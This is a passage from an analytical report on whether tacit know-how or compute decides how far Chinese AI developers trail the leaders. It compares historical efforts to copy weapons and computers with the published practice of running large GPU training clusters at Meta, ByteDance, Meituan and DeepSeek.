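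The short lag is hard to explain on this view. Suppose that capability depends only on compute and efficiency, that everyone learns every new method at once, and that efficiency triples each year, the rate Dotterrer gives. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 25 months, or in about 13 if its own compute also tripled each year. Estimates of the actual lag are closer to six months. Perhaps followers get a lot of help from the leaders' outputs, or perhaps the relevant gap in compute is smaller than tenfold. Ho's figure covers all spending on compute, including compute used to serve customers, and Anthropic has many more customers than MiniMax and Zhipu.

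### Chips as a way to buy know-how

Someone who thinks know-how matters more can accept nearly all of Ho's evidence and still object to the conclusion. If most compute goes into experiments, then much of what companies gain from chips is knowledge of what works. Ho also notes that the best models don't always have the most training compute, and thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Evidently, a company can buy many chips and still get less from them than its rivals do.

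In his 2024 interview, Liang roughly estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice the compute of the best international ones because their model design and training were weaker, and that less efficient use of data doubled this again. They would therefore need four times the compute even with equal chips. If efficiency triples each year, that gap equals about 15 months of progress. The estimate is old and Liang offered no measurements, but by his figures, missing know-how set Chinese companies back almost as much as a large shortage of chips would have.

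The two explanations predict different outcomes if a follower suddenly gets ten times as many chips. Ho's argument implies that the follower should catch up about as soon as it can finish its experiments and a new training run. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, the follower should waste much of the new compute for a year or more while its engineers learn to use it. The table lists similar tests for the other points in dispute.

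| Question | Know-how is hard to acquire | Know-how spreads within months | Chips decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of copying | Copiers take years even with the designs, unless experienced people help them | Copiers are quick once someone has shown that a thing works, if they can get the materials | Copiers take as long as they need to get the scarce equipment |
| Large clusters | Engineers have to learn on large clusters of their own | Papers and a few good hires are enough for a competent team | Companies that can buy large clusters soon learn to run them |
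| Published recipes | Other teams follow the recipe and fall short | Other teams get close within months | Other teams get close if they can afford the compute, and leaders use the recipe too |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Hiding them sets followers back | Followers soon find another way | Hiding them costs followers some efficiency but rarely changes who leads |
| Training environments | Followers stay weak at long tasks until they have built and debugged their own | Vendors and open projects soon supply good ones | Followers can build them but can't afford enough training attempts |
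| Theft | Code and weights help little without the people, unless the valuable part is a short secret | Stolen files save a few months | Stolen weights save a training run, but the thief still needs chips to use and improve them |
| Lag | It grows as leaders publish less, even where chips are equal | It stays at a few months whatever leaders hide | It follows the gap in compute |

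## What past attempts to copy complex technology show

Engineers have sometimes copied a complicated machine in two or three years and sometimes taken longer than its inventors did. Many of the best-known attempts are Soviet, because the Soviet government often preferred copying a proven design to risking a new one.

### Copying with the original in hand

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet government kept them. Stalin ordered a copy in 1945. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one of the aircraft apart, and the copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. Tupolev's engineers had complete aircraft to measure, and a Soviet engine whose makers had learned their trade by building American engines under licence. But they didn't have American materials. For example, Soviet mills didn't roll aluminium sheet in the inch thicknesses used in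 the B-29, so the engineers had to recalculate strength and weight throughout the airframe. The Tu-4 still came out only about 1% heavier than the original, and Soviet factories built more than 800. By the early 1950s, however, jet fighters had made bombers of this type easy to shoot down.

The Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile, was easier to copy. In September 1958 a Taiwanese fighter fired one at a Chinese MiG, and by the usual account it stuck in the aircraft without exploding. China passed the missile to the Soviet Union, which within about three years had its own version in service, the K-13, that worked much like the original. Soviet engineers had little experience of small guided missiles, and one later compared the Sidewinder to a university course in missile design. But it had very few moving parts, and a good engineer could work out most of its design by looking inside.

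Attempts to copy computers had more mixed results. IBM announced its System/360 family in 1964, and at the end of the decade the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build compatible machines. The first ones appeared in about 1972, after IBM had announced its next family, System/370, in 1970. The copiers had IBM's published manuals, which specified every instruction the machines executed, and they obtained IBM's operating systems, which ran on the copies with modest changes. But they couldn't match the quality of IBM's components and manufacturing. The copies were less reliable than the originals, and their disk drives were a persistent weakness.

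### Copying from a description

Those who tried to copy the atomic bomb had at best a description to work from. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined how the bomb spread and what its designers remembered of their work in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. MacKenzie gives the details in *Knowing Machines*.

The Soviet team that copied the American plutonium bomb had good physicists, Stalin's full backing, and a diagram and detailed description of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. It still took four years, slightly longer than the original project, to test a very close copy in 1949. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the American calculations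 and experiments. In the American design, a shell of high explosive goes off at every point at once and squeezes a ball of plutonium. Casting the explosives and setting them off at the same instant seem to have been harder than the nuclear physics, and the project had to bring in senior engineers to help.

Britain started work on its bomb in 1947 and tested it five years later, in 1952. It could also draw on more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. They wrote a manual from memory that they hoped would spare the country "all the laborious Los Alamos work." But none of them knew how to make a crucible for molten plutonium, and nobody could stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The British also used a different core from the original because they wanted to finish assembling the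 bomb in flight.

The British took longer than a team that had only documents, which is odd if know-how travels mainly with people. Other branches of the British government were slow to release skilled staff, and the country had less to spend on making plutonium. MacKenzie warns against reading too much into these times, because every country also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. France apparently had no design to copy and also took about five years. Many French officials thought only a superpower could build a bomb until the British test changed their minds. Knowing that another medium-sized country had built one may have helped France about as much as the manual helped Britain.

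Some evidence from nuclear weapons programs counts against tacit knowledge as a barrier to copying. Every country's first nuclear test seems to have worked, which is surprising if the skill can't be written down. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than it had, so a follower may need much less help after its first success. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, provides weak evidence on the other side. Its first two bombs failed in 1953 even though its staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but the laboratory had deliberately chosen an untried design.

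Harry Collins's study of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, is better evidence because the machine was small and its parts were cheap. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970, and Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build one. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none had succeeded using only published papers or advice from people who hadn't built one. They needed contact with a successful builder, and even that sometimes wasn't enough. The papers didn't mention, for example, that certain electrical leads had to be very short. Physicists had similar trouble with early cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, says that builders often couldn't make one work without a student of its inventor, despite the many papers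 the inventor's group had published.

### Losing the skill and relearning it

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from the bomb's history that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers retired without successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. The textbooks would survive, but a later generation would have to recreate the skill. American designers told them that a newcomer might need ten years of training, and that the country had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One had tried and failed to put the knowledge into a classified textbook. Some of the designers had a motive to stress judgement and experience, because they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie also concedes that basic bombs may need less of this judgement than the advanced ones his interviewees worked on.

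Fogbank, a material in American warheads, provides a partial test of whether a technology can be copied without tacit knowledge. The United States made it in the 1980s and later wanted more, but the people who had worked on it had retired or moved on, and most of the records were gone. Although the country still had its laboratories and budget, reproducing Fogbank took more than a decade and $69 million, according to The Washington Post's *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019).

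Relearning can also be quick. Iran had the materials and plenty of information for its uranium centrifuges, but many of the machines destroyed themselves. Engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) thinks Iran lost some centrifuges and probably weeks of work because of the mistake. She also finds that countries with successful nuclear programmes almost never recruited foreigners, and instead sent their own scientists to train abroad and then brought them home.

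Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but it causes more early failures, higher costs and delays. He adds that skill can be built into equipment. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine instead.

### What ordinary firms pay

Most imitation involves commercial products, and economists have measured some of it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) used figures from firms on 48 new products in the American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. It compared the imitator's cost and time with the innovator's, counting everything from research to setting up the factory. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. In this report's terms, the average replication discount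 was about 35%.

Imitation costs varied widely around the average. In about half the cases, the imitator's cost was either below 40% or above 90% of the innovator's. In about one case in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating. Mansfield and his colleagues attributed this largely to the innovator's know-how, which came from long experience with related products and which patents didn't reveal.

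Moving know-how is expensive even when its owner wants to share it. Teece (1977), in *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms*, studied 26 projects in which companies set up production abroad using technology they already had. Engineers' visits, training and debugging made up an average of 19% of a project's total cost, ranging from 2% to 59%. The cost was lower when the company had transferred the same technology before. An AI follower usually lacks this cooperation, so it presumably has to pay more or do without some of the knowledge.

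Industrial espionage helped East Germany narrow its productivity gap with West Germany, but its industry remained far behind. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used East German foreign intelligence records of what informants delivered from 1970 to 1989. They compared the flow of information to each industry with that industry's productivity gap between East and West Germany. They estimate that without the spying, the average gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger at the end of the Cold War. A small number of high-quality reports produced most of the gain, and industries that were already closer to the West German level gained more.

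That last result agrees with the idea of absorptive capacity and with Andrea and Mauro Gilli's claim in The Washington Post that stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only a few problems left to solve. A leading Chinese AI company is much closer to that position than most East German factories were.

### Whether complexity has ended cheap copying

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons used to be cheap and no longer is. Combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of pairs of parts that might interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of parts. With n parts it is:

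n(n − 1) / 2

A machine with 500 parts has about 125,000 possible pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

The Gillis argue that this growth has made copying harder in two ways. First, a copier needs a far more advanced and specialised industry before it can use a foreign design. In the First World War, carmakers could switch to aircraft engines, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable one within a year of starting. A modern car factory has almost none of the laboratories, tools or staff needed to build a stealth fighter. Second, the knowledge is harder to obtain, because engineers now learn what works through years of testing, and thousands of them each hold a small part of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so one defector can't bring the design with him.

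The Gillis compare two attempts. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although its navy had ignored early intelligence about the ship and held back research on turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, aiming to match the American F-22. It had far more help than Germany, including some 50 terabytes of stolen American data, a crashed American stealth aircraft, and Russian engines and training. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, after about twenty years, and the Gillis still judged it inferior to the F-22. They estimate that China saved only 14 to 20% per aircraft, though the prices they quote, $100 to $120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply 16 to 30%.

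Engines were the greatest difficulty. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the one intended for the J-20 exploded during a ground test in 2015, and engineers reportedly hadn't found the cause by 2018. At one point the Chinese engines in a fighter copied from Russia's Su-27 needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for the original. Mauro Gilli told Gady of The Diplomat that tiny mistakes can ruin a modern weapon, including impurities in a turbine blade and cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter.

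Countries that started out richer than China have also struggled to copy complex technology. Japan had decades of cooperation with the United States when it developed its F-2 from the American F-16, but the F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much. Even the United States would have had to spend about $10 billion to restart production of its own F-22, according to an air force study done six years after the line closed.

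Scarce equipment explains some of these failures just as well as missing knowledge does. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough. Robert Farley, a political scientist, argued in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that export controls and intellectual property law probably keep countries such as China from catching up by limiting access to key parts of the industrial base. Copying may therefore be slow because of these restrictions rather than because the knowledge is hard to acquire.

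Farley also objected to the comparison itself because Dreadnought combined existing technologies and the F-22 didn't, the Gillis report in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The objection is strong because a new arrangement of familiar parts should be easier to copy than a set of new parts in any era. Farley added that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else.

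Two other political scientists, Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, responded to the article in the same journal, in an exchange published as *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz had earlier written that specific technologies aren't difficult to copy, and warned that growing overlap with commercial industry could make military technology easier to steal. His warning applies better to AI than to fighter aircraft, because commercial companies build the frontier models.

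China has made clear progress since 2019. It showed J-20s with Chinese engines at the Zhuhai air show in 2021, and its air force now flies the aircraft in large numbers. Photographs from 2023 appeared to show one with the WS-15, the engine originally meant for it, and China publicly unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in 2024. The problem may not be fully solved, since China doesn't publish how long its engines last and its C919 airliner still uses engines from a French-American company. This progress weakens the Gillis' forecast that China wouldn't catch up any time soon, though they never said catching up was impossible. It weakens their claim about cost much less, because China had been working on such engines since the 1980s.

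### How far AI resembles these cases

Small errors usually do less harm in training an AI model than in building a jet engine. An error of a tenth of a millimetre in the engine can cause a stall, whereas a slightly wrong data mixture usually produces a slightly worse model, which the developer can still use while working on the next one.

AI systems are also easier to test than nuclear weapons were. A small training experiment takes hours or days, and engineers can record whatever they like inside the run. Bomb designers couldn't put instruments where they most wanted them, because the instruments would have stopped the bomb from working. They considered a prediction within 25% of the measured yield pretty good.

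Engineers can copy software perfectly but not the skill of producing it, and MacKenzie sees no reason in principle why recreating a skill should be easier than creating it was. The Gillis blame software for most of the delays in advanced weapons, where a small mistake among millions of lines of code can ground an aircraft. But their argument about specialised industry applies poorly to AI. AI developers mostly buy commercial chips, use similar programming tools and hire from the same universities, so they are closer to the carmakers of 1915.

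The analogy with weapons is strongest for very large training runs, where a follower is in something like the position of the Chinese engine designers. Some problems appear only at full size, so a follower can't find them in smaller, cheaper runs. Each failure is expensive, and companies rarely publish what went wrong.

Of these cases, the TEA laser and System/360 probably resemble AI most. The laser builders knew the design worked and had the papers and parts, but the papers left out important details. An AI company has an advantage over them because it can test thousands of settings automatically. The System/360 copiers could reproduce the software but not the hardware, and IBM had moved on by the time their machines were ready. People who think chips are the deciding factor describe China's current position in AI in much the same way. The Tu-4 and the K-13 are poor guides to copying a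 closed model because the copier has nothing to take apart. They are better guides to copying open-weight models, and perhaps stolen ones, though engineers could learn more about building the next bomber from a captured one than they can about training the next model from a model's weights.

Relative to the time it takes to develop, AI may be no easier to copy than an ordinary industrial product. Chinese developers trail by months, while the weapons copiers took years, but AI models also take less time to develop than weapons. Suppose a follower starts work on the day the leader releases a model and needs 70% of the leader's development time, which was Mansfield's average. If the leader took ten months, the follower finishes seven months after the release, which is close to estimates of China's lag.

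The choice of cases can make copying look harder or easier than it is, because easy copies of ordinary products are rarely written about and abandoned copies may leave little to study. MacKenzie's list of nuclear programmes includes only those that apparently succeeded. It omits Iraq, which was the most successful of the later programmes at buying equipment but, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, still hadn't solved all the problems of bomb design when it lost the Gulf War. The Gillis compare one quick success with one long struggle, and the two differ in century, country and machine, so complexity is only one of several possible explanations for the different outcomes. The date at which a study ends also matters. A historian who stopped in 1948 would have counted the Soviet bomb as a failure, and the Gillis' study, which ends in 2018,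 would miss any later success.

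## Whether running very large training clusters can be learned from papers

The chips in an AI cluster are fairly reliable one at a time. If each fails on average once in 50,000 hours, its owner can expect nearly six years of work from it. But a large pretraining run needs thousands of chips at once, and in synchronous training, the usual method, they all have to finish a step and exchange results before any of them can start the next. One failed chip therefore stops the whole job. With 16,000 chips, that happens about every three hours:

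50,000 hours / 16,000 ≈ 3.1 hours

Meta reported almost exactly this rate in its 2024 paper on Llama 3, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs (the graphics processors that most developers use as AI chips). At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

After a failure, the developer replaces the broken machine and reloads the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of the run. It loses the restart time, R, and the work done since the checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints, T. If failures come every M minutes, the share of time that goes into useful training is roughly:

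1 − (R + T/2) / M

For chips that fail once in 50,000 hours, the formula gives these shares:

| Procedure | 16,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Save every 30 minutes, restart in 10 minutes | 87% | 17% |
| Save every 5 minutes, restart in 10 minutes | 93% | 58% |
| Save every 20 seconds, restart in 90 seconds | 99% | 94% |

A mediocre procedure that is tolerable at 16,000 chips is nearly useless at 100,000. Saving checkpoints more often helps, but each save takes time. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a standard checkpoint stopped training for about 13 seconds in tests on 16,384 chips. Their system, ByteRobust, copies the state to other machines while training continues and stops it for only about 0.02 seconds, so ByteDance can save after every step.

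Restarts are harder to speed up because they take longer on bigger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, just setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

### Finding the fault

Most faults are easy to find. In three months of records from ByteDance's training platform, about 70% of incidents came with an error message or some other clear sign, and engineers usually located the cause within 15 minutes. Many network faults clear up by themselves, so ByteDance tolerates a couple of alerts within five minutes before it removes a machine.

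Sometimes a job hangs, and standard software may wait half an hour or more before it reports an error. ByteRobust checks which part of the program each machine has reached. Healthy machines are mostly at the same point, so it identifies the ones that differ and removes the whole group they belong to, even though usually only one or two machines in the group are faulty. In one case it removed six machines. Engineers needed several days of testing to find the two with defective chips, but training had resumed long before then.

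A slow machine is hard to identify because all the others have to wait for it, which makes every machine in the cluster look equally slow. Meta's engineers look for the machine that spends the least time waiting, since the slowest one finishes last and has little to wait for.

The worst faults are silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong number without any error message. The next exchange of results can then spread the damage to every other machine. Meta traced one case to 32 adjacent parameters, out of two trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. At ByteDance, Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70% of such faults. When other checks find nothing, ByteDance runs a shortened job on small groups of machines, then regroups the machines and repeats the test. With 24 machines, the first round uses six groups of four neighbours, and the second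 uses six groups made by taking every sixth machine. The faulty machine is the only one in both of the groups that fail.

A sudden jump in the loss may come from a corrupted chip, bad data or a bug in the code. Depending on the cause, the team might skip some data, change a setting, go back to an earlier checkpoint or do nothing. When the loss stopped being a valid number, ByteRobust took over an hour on average to resume training, compared with a minute and a half for the most common hardware error.

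### What developers have published

Meta's 2022 logbook for OPT-175B is the closest thing to a diary of a training run. The staff trained the model on 992 chips over about two months, restarting the run by hand at least 35 times and replacing more than 100 machines. When the loss went wrong, they lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

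This is now dated, as is ByteDance's MegaScale, a 2024 system that trained a model of the same size on 12,288 chips. According to Wan and colleagues, MegaScale could detect a problem from a drop in network traffic, but engineers had to find the faulty machine themselves. ByteRobust automated most of that work. In a three-month run on 9,600 chips, 97% of the time went to useful training.

The most detailed accounts of clusters with about 100,000 chips come from Meta. Salpekar and colleagues give a failure every 18 minutes, though they call this an estimate in one place and production data in another. A restart takes 10 of those minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training, even before subtracting the work lost since the last checkpoint. Their solution is to divide the chips into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. If a chip fails, only its group of 8,192 has to restart, and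 the other eleven carry on after a pause. The returning group copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes zeros to the next exchange, after which all 12 are identical again. The pauses add up to three minutes per failure, and for seven more minutes the cluster works at eleven-twelfths of its strength:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The result rests on a single test because the engineers didn't have the resources to run it repeatedly. They deliberately killed one group and learned that the pause was longer than they expected, partly because of a bug and partly because of a system that smooths the cluster's power use. Each added 45 seconds.

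OpenAI has published much less about its clusters. Its staff discussed training GPT-4.5, a very large model from 2025, in a recorded conversation. *GPT-4.5*, a web page of annotated extracts from a rough transcript, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect saying that the run needed more chips than any one cluster had, so the company spread it over several. He said the run was "at the edge of what we could keep up with." A bug in a routine for adding up numbers caused silent errors and took a great deal of work to find, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

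### What a reader can use

A competent team can learn a lot from these papers, including the overall designs, a common measure of useful time, and how often each kind of fault occurs, so it knows what to prepare for. In a Meta run on about 32,000 chips, for example, faulty memory on the chips caused 23% of unexpected interruptions and faulty computing circuits only 7%. Some of the software is also public. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) links to the code of the communication library that Meta built for Llama 4. With this library, training on 96,000 chips started as much as 11 times faster.

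Other researchers have already built on the published work. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) appeared within months of the ByteRobust paper and adapts fault recovery to reinforcement learning. In a test with a small model and very frequent failures, its system kept training productive 80% of the time and outperformed ByteRobust.

Diagnosis is harder to learn from a paper, because one symptom can have many causes. In one month, ByteDance's larger jobs failed 62 times because a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. The company's own code caused 41 of these failures, and hardware or system software caused the other 21. A newcomer will have different bugs in its code, so it can't use ByteDance's proportions to identify the cause of a particular failure.

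ByteDance publishes some of its thresholds. It treats a fivefold jump in the loss or ten minutes without network traffic as a warning sign. Anyone can copy these numbers, but they still have to learn how many false alarms the numbers produce on their own machines.

The judgement about when to stop a run seems hardest to pass on. OpenAI's staff said that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time, and that fewer false alarms would mean they weren't watching closely enough. They also kept investigating a fault that appeared only once in a hundred or a thousand steps, though it would have been easy to dismiss. A newcomer could read both stories and still not know whether its own problem was harmless or a real fault.

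Experience on a smaller cluster doesn't fully prepare a team for a larger one. Meta's run on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server holds the usual eight chips, that rate implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips. Meta's figure for a cluster that size is one every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often. The larger cluster may have had newer machines or a more fragile network, or Meta may have counted differently.

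Engineers can, however, practise without the chips. Meta built a tool that imitates a cluster of 100,000 GPUs on ordinary processors, skipping the actual calculations. In the simulation, the procedure for agreeing which groups were healthy took nine seconds at full size. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready, and the procedure took the same time there. The tool can't find faults in the GPUs or in the code that runs on them, but a follower short of chips could learn quite a lot this way.

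### How much the skill is worth

Raising useful time from 44% to 80% is like having 1.8 times as many chips. If compute efficiency triples each year, this gain equals about six months of progress, which is as long as many estimates of China's entire lag. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, raising useful time from 90% to 97% equals less than a month of progress.

Both figures overstate what a follower loses because they treat all its compute as one big run. Experiments usually need fewer chips, so they fail less often. If the final run takes a fifth of the compute, a team that manages 44% instead of 80% uses about 16% more compute in total. It also waits longer for the model, perhaps by several weeks.

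Tuning for speed may matter more than surviving failures. ByteDance started its two large runs with fairly naive code and kept improving it during training. By the end, its chips did 1.25 times as much useful calculation per second in one run and 1.58 times as much in the other. Wan and colleagues describe the kinds of improvement, but a rival with a different model would have to redo most of the tuning. Even an experienced team has more to learn whenever it changes what it is doing. Late in the runs, ByteDance trained on very long texts for the first time, and several code failures followed.

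### Whether this is an American skill

One of the best accounts of running large clusters comes from ByteDance, a Chinese company, which suggests that the skill is not uniquely American. ByteDance's 97% matches the top of the 95 to 97% range that Meta reports for its run on 32,000 chips, though Meta used more than three times as many chips, so its result was probably harder to achieve. Salpekar and colleagues also cite ByteDance as using the same basic design as the system they set out to improve.

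American companies are not all equally skilled at running very large training clusters. Google has disclosed that it can keep training Gemini on fewer chips after a local failure, but Meta's engineers complain that Google gave no further details and that they had to work out their own version.

An American advantage is more likely in running clusters of 100,000 chips or more, a scale at which Meta has published results and ByteDance hasn't. A Chinese company that can't buy that many good chips can't practise running such a cluster, but it would also have little use for the skill.

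### From Nvidia to Chinese chips

At the end of June 2026, the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it claims to have trained entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Meituan started its LongCat team in 2023 and launched its first model only in late 2025, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. If the training claim is true, it is the best evidence that a newcomer can learn to run a very large cluster quickly.

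Meituan's description page for *LongCat-2.0* mentions more than 35 trillion tokens of training data and "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes." Presumably this means that the training itself never went wrong in a way that forced the team to go back to a much earlier checkpoint. Some hardware must still have failed. If Meituan's chips were as reliable as the ones Meta used for Llama 3, one would have failed every hour.

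Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checks whether the numbers add up. LongCat-2.0 uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham's main estimate is that 50,000 chips could complete Meituan's training run in about 33 days, and he considers the company's account feasible. The estimate assumes that the chips reach 30% of their theoretical speed while training and that 40 to 75% of the total time goes to useful training. Meituan hasn't published its chips' actual speed, its failure rate or the time it lost to restarts, and nobody outside the company can verify the run.

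A badly run cluster could therefore have produced the same model, since a run with 40% useful time would have taken longer but still finished. If Meituan's claim is true, it shows that a newcomer can complete a run of this size, but it gives little information about how well Meituan operated the cluster.

Outsiders disagree about which chip Meituan used. Cunningham infers from the limited memory that it was something like Huawei's Ascend 910B, and rules out the newer 910C because that has 128 gigabytes. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that many people think it was the 910C, which combines two pieces of silicon with 64 gigabytes each. If Meituan counted each piece separately, its 50,000 chips might be 25,000 910Cs.

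Nobody could download LongCat-2.0 when Meituan announced it, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Meituan released the weights about a week later. China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026) reports that Huawei and two other Chinese chipmakers quickly confirmed that their chips supported the model. But a model that runs on Chinese chips could have been trained on other chips, so this doesn't help confirm the claim about training.

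Cunningham took the 30% figure from Huawei, which reported it for a carefully tuned run of its own model, Pangu Ultra, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's figure is better documented than Meituan's but less informative about whether the skill carries over. Huawei designs the chips and writes their software, so its engineers can ask a colleague when something goes wrong. A customer who learned on Nvidia hardware can't do that, or at least has to wait longer for an answer.

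Successful runs on small Ascend clusters are also weak evidence. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a stable run that fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on 128 Ascend 910C chips. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours, a cluster of that size would average about 16 days between failures. The run shows that the software works, but it could reveal little about the problems of a 50,000-chip cluster.

Some of the skill learned on Nvidia hardware should carry over to other chips, because machines of any make can hang, slow down or corrupt data. Calculations that give exactly the same result every time help expose silent corruption on any chip. Meituan described this method in its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), several months before Meta's paper on 100,000 GPUs. ByteDance's practice of removing a whole suspect group of machines may be even more useful on Chinese chips, since Wan and colleagues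 recommend it especially for new hardware whose diagnostic tools are still poor.

The error codes, communication software and behaviour of low-precision arithmetic are different, though, and engineers have to learn them again. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw computing power of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much training in practice. If that is right, Huawei's customers lose almost half of the training performance they should get from their chips to communication delays, failures and less mature software, though practice should reduce some of this loss. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

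### What would settle the question

Meituan could partly answer this question by publishing how many hours it lost each week and why. If its share of useful training time was close to ByteDance's 97% from the start, papers and experienced hires can replace most of the practice. If the share began near 40% and climbed over several months, the team had to learn on its own cluster. It would also help to have the same figures from an experienced team starting on new machines, because new clusters tend to have early problems whoever runs them.

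Controlled tests are only beginning. According to *FailBench* (October 2026), nobody had published a comparison of the main recovery methods on the same cluster with the same failures across different training designs. *FailBench* compares eight of these methods, but it tests how software recovers from a crash, and people are needed mostly for faults that give no obvious sign.

A better test would give the same papers and the same cluster to two teams, only one of which had run thousands of chips before. Someone else would then plant slow machines and silent errors in the cluster and measure how long each team took to find them. The test needn't cost much by the industry's standards. Meta has already planted about 1,500 faults in jobs of a few hundred GPUs each to test its diagnostic software.

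## How DeepSeek built its own infrastructure under chip limits

DeepSeek's engineers learned to run a large cluster before they began training language models. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023, but his hedge fund, High-Flyer, had been collecting Nvidia chips for years. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) quotes an interview in which Liang said the fund began with one graphics card and had 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and eventually 10,000.

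### A cheap cluster, built early

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that the fund High-Flyer built in 2021. High-Flyer bought the chips as cards for ordinary servers, where they had to communicate through the server's main processor. Nvidia's own server, the DGX, connects its eight chips directly. Each card did the central calculations at about 83% of the speed of a chip in a DGX, and the cluster cost about half as much as one made of DGX servers. The United States didn't restrict A100 sales to China until 2022, so High-Flyer accepted the slower connections to save money.

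Slow connections matter because each chip works out its own corrections to the model, and the chips then have to add them together. Nvidia's standard software did this badly on the cheap servers. DeepSeek's engineers consulted AMD and Nvidia and learned that the servers' AMD processors lacked a feature that speeds up transfers to the network. They wrote a replacement called HFReduce. The eight chips in each server copy their corrections into the server's ordinary memory, the main processor adds them up, and only the sum crosses the network. HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's software.

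The team also wrote a file system, 3FS, that could save a checkpoint within seconds, and they typically saved one every five minutes. A scheduler interrupted and resumed jobs to keep the chips busy, and a weekly test checked for faulty machines. The engineers still ran into silent errors that made the loss explode. The software team had several dozen people, according to An and colleagues.

The published training runs were small for a cluster of 10,000 chips. The largest language-model test in the paper used 640 chips, and efficiency at that size was 76%, down from 93% at 320 chips. DeepSeek had therefore learned to keep the cluster busy with many jobs, which is easier than keeping all its chips synchronized on one.

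### Training on the H800

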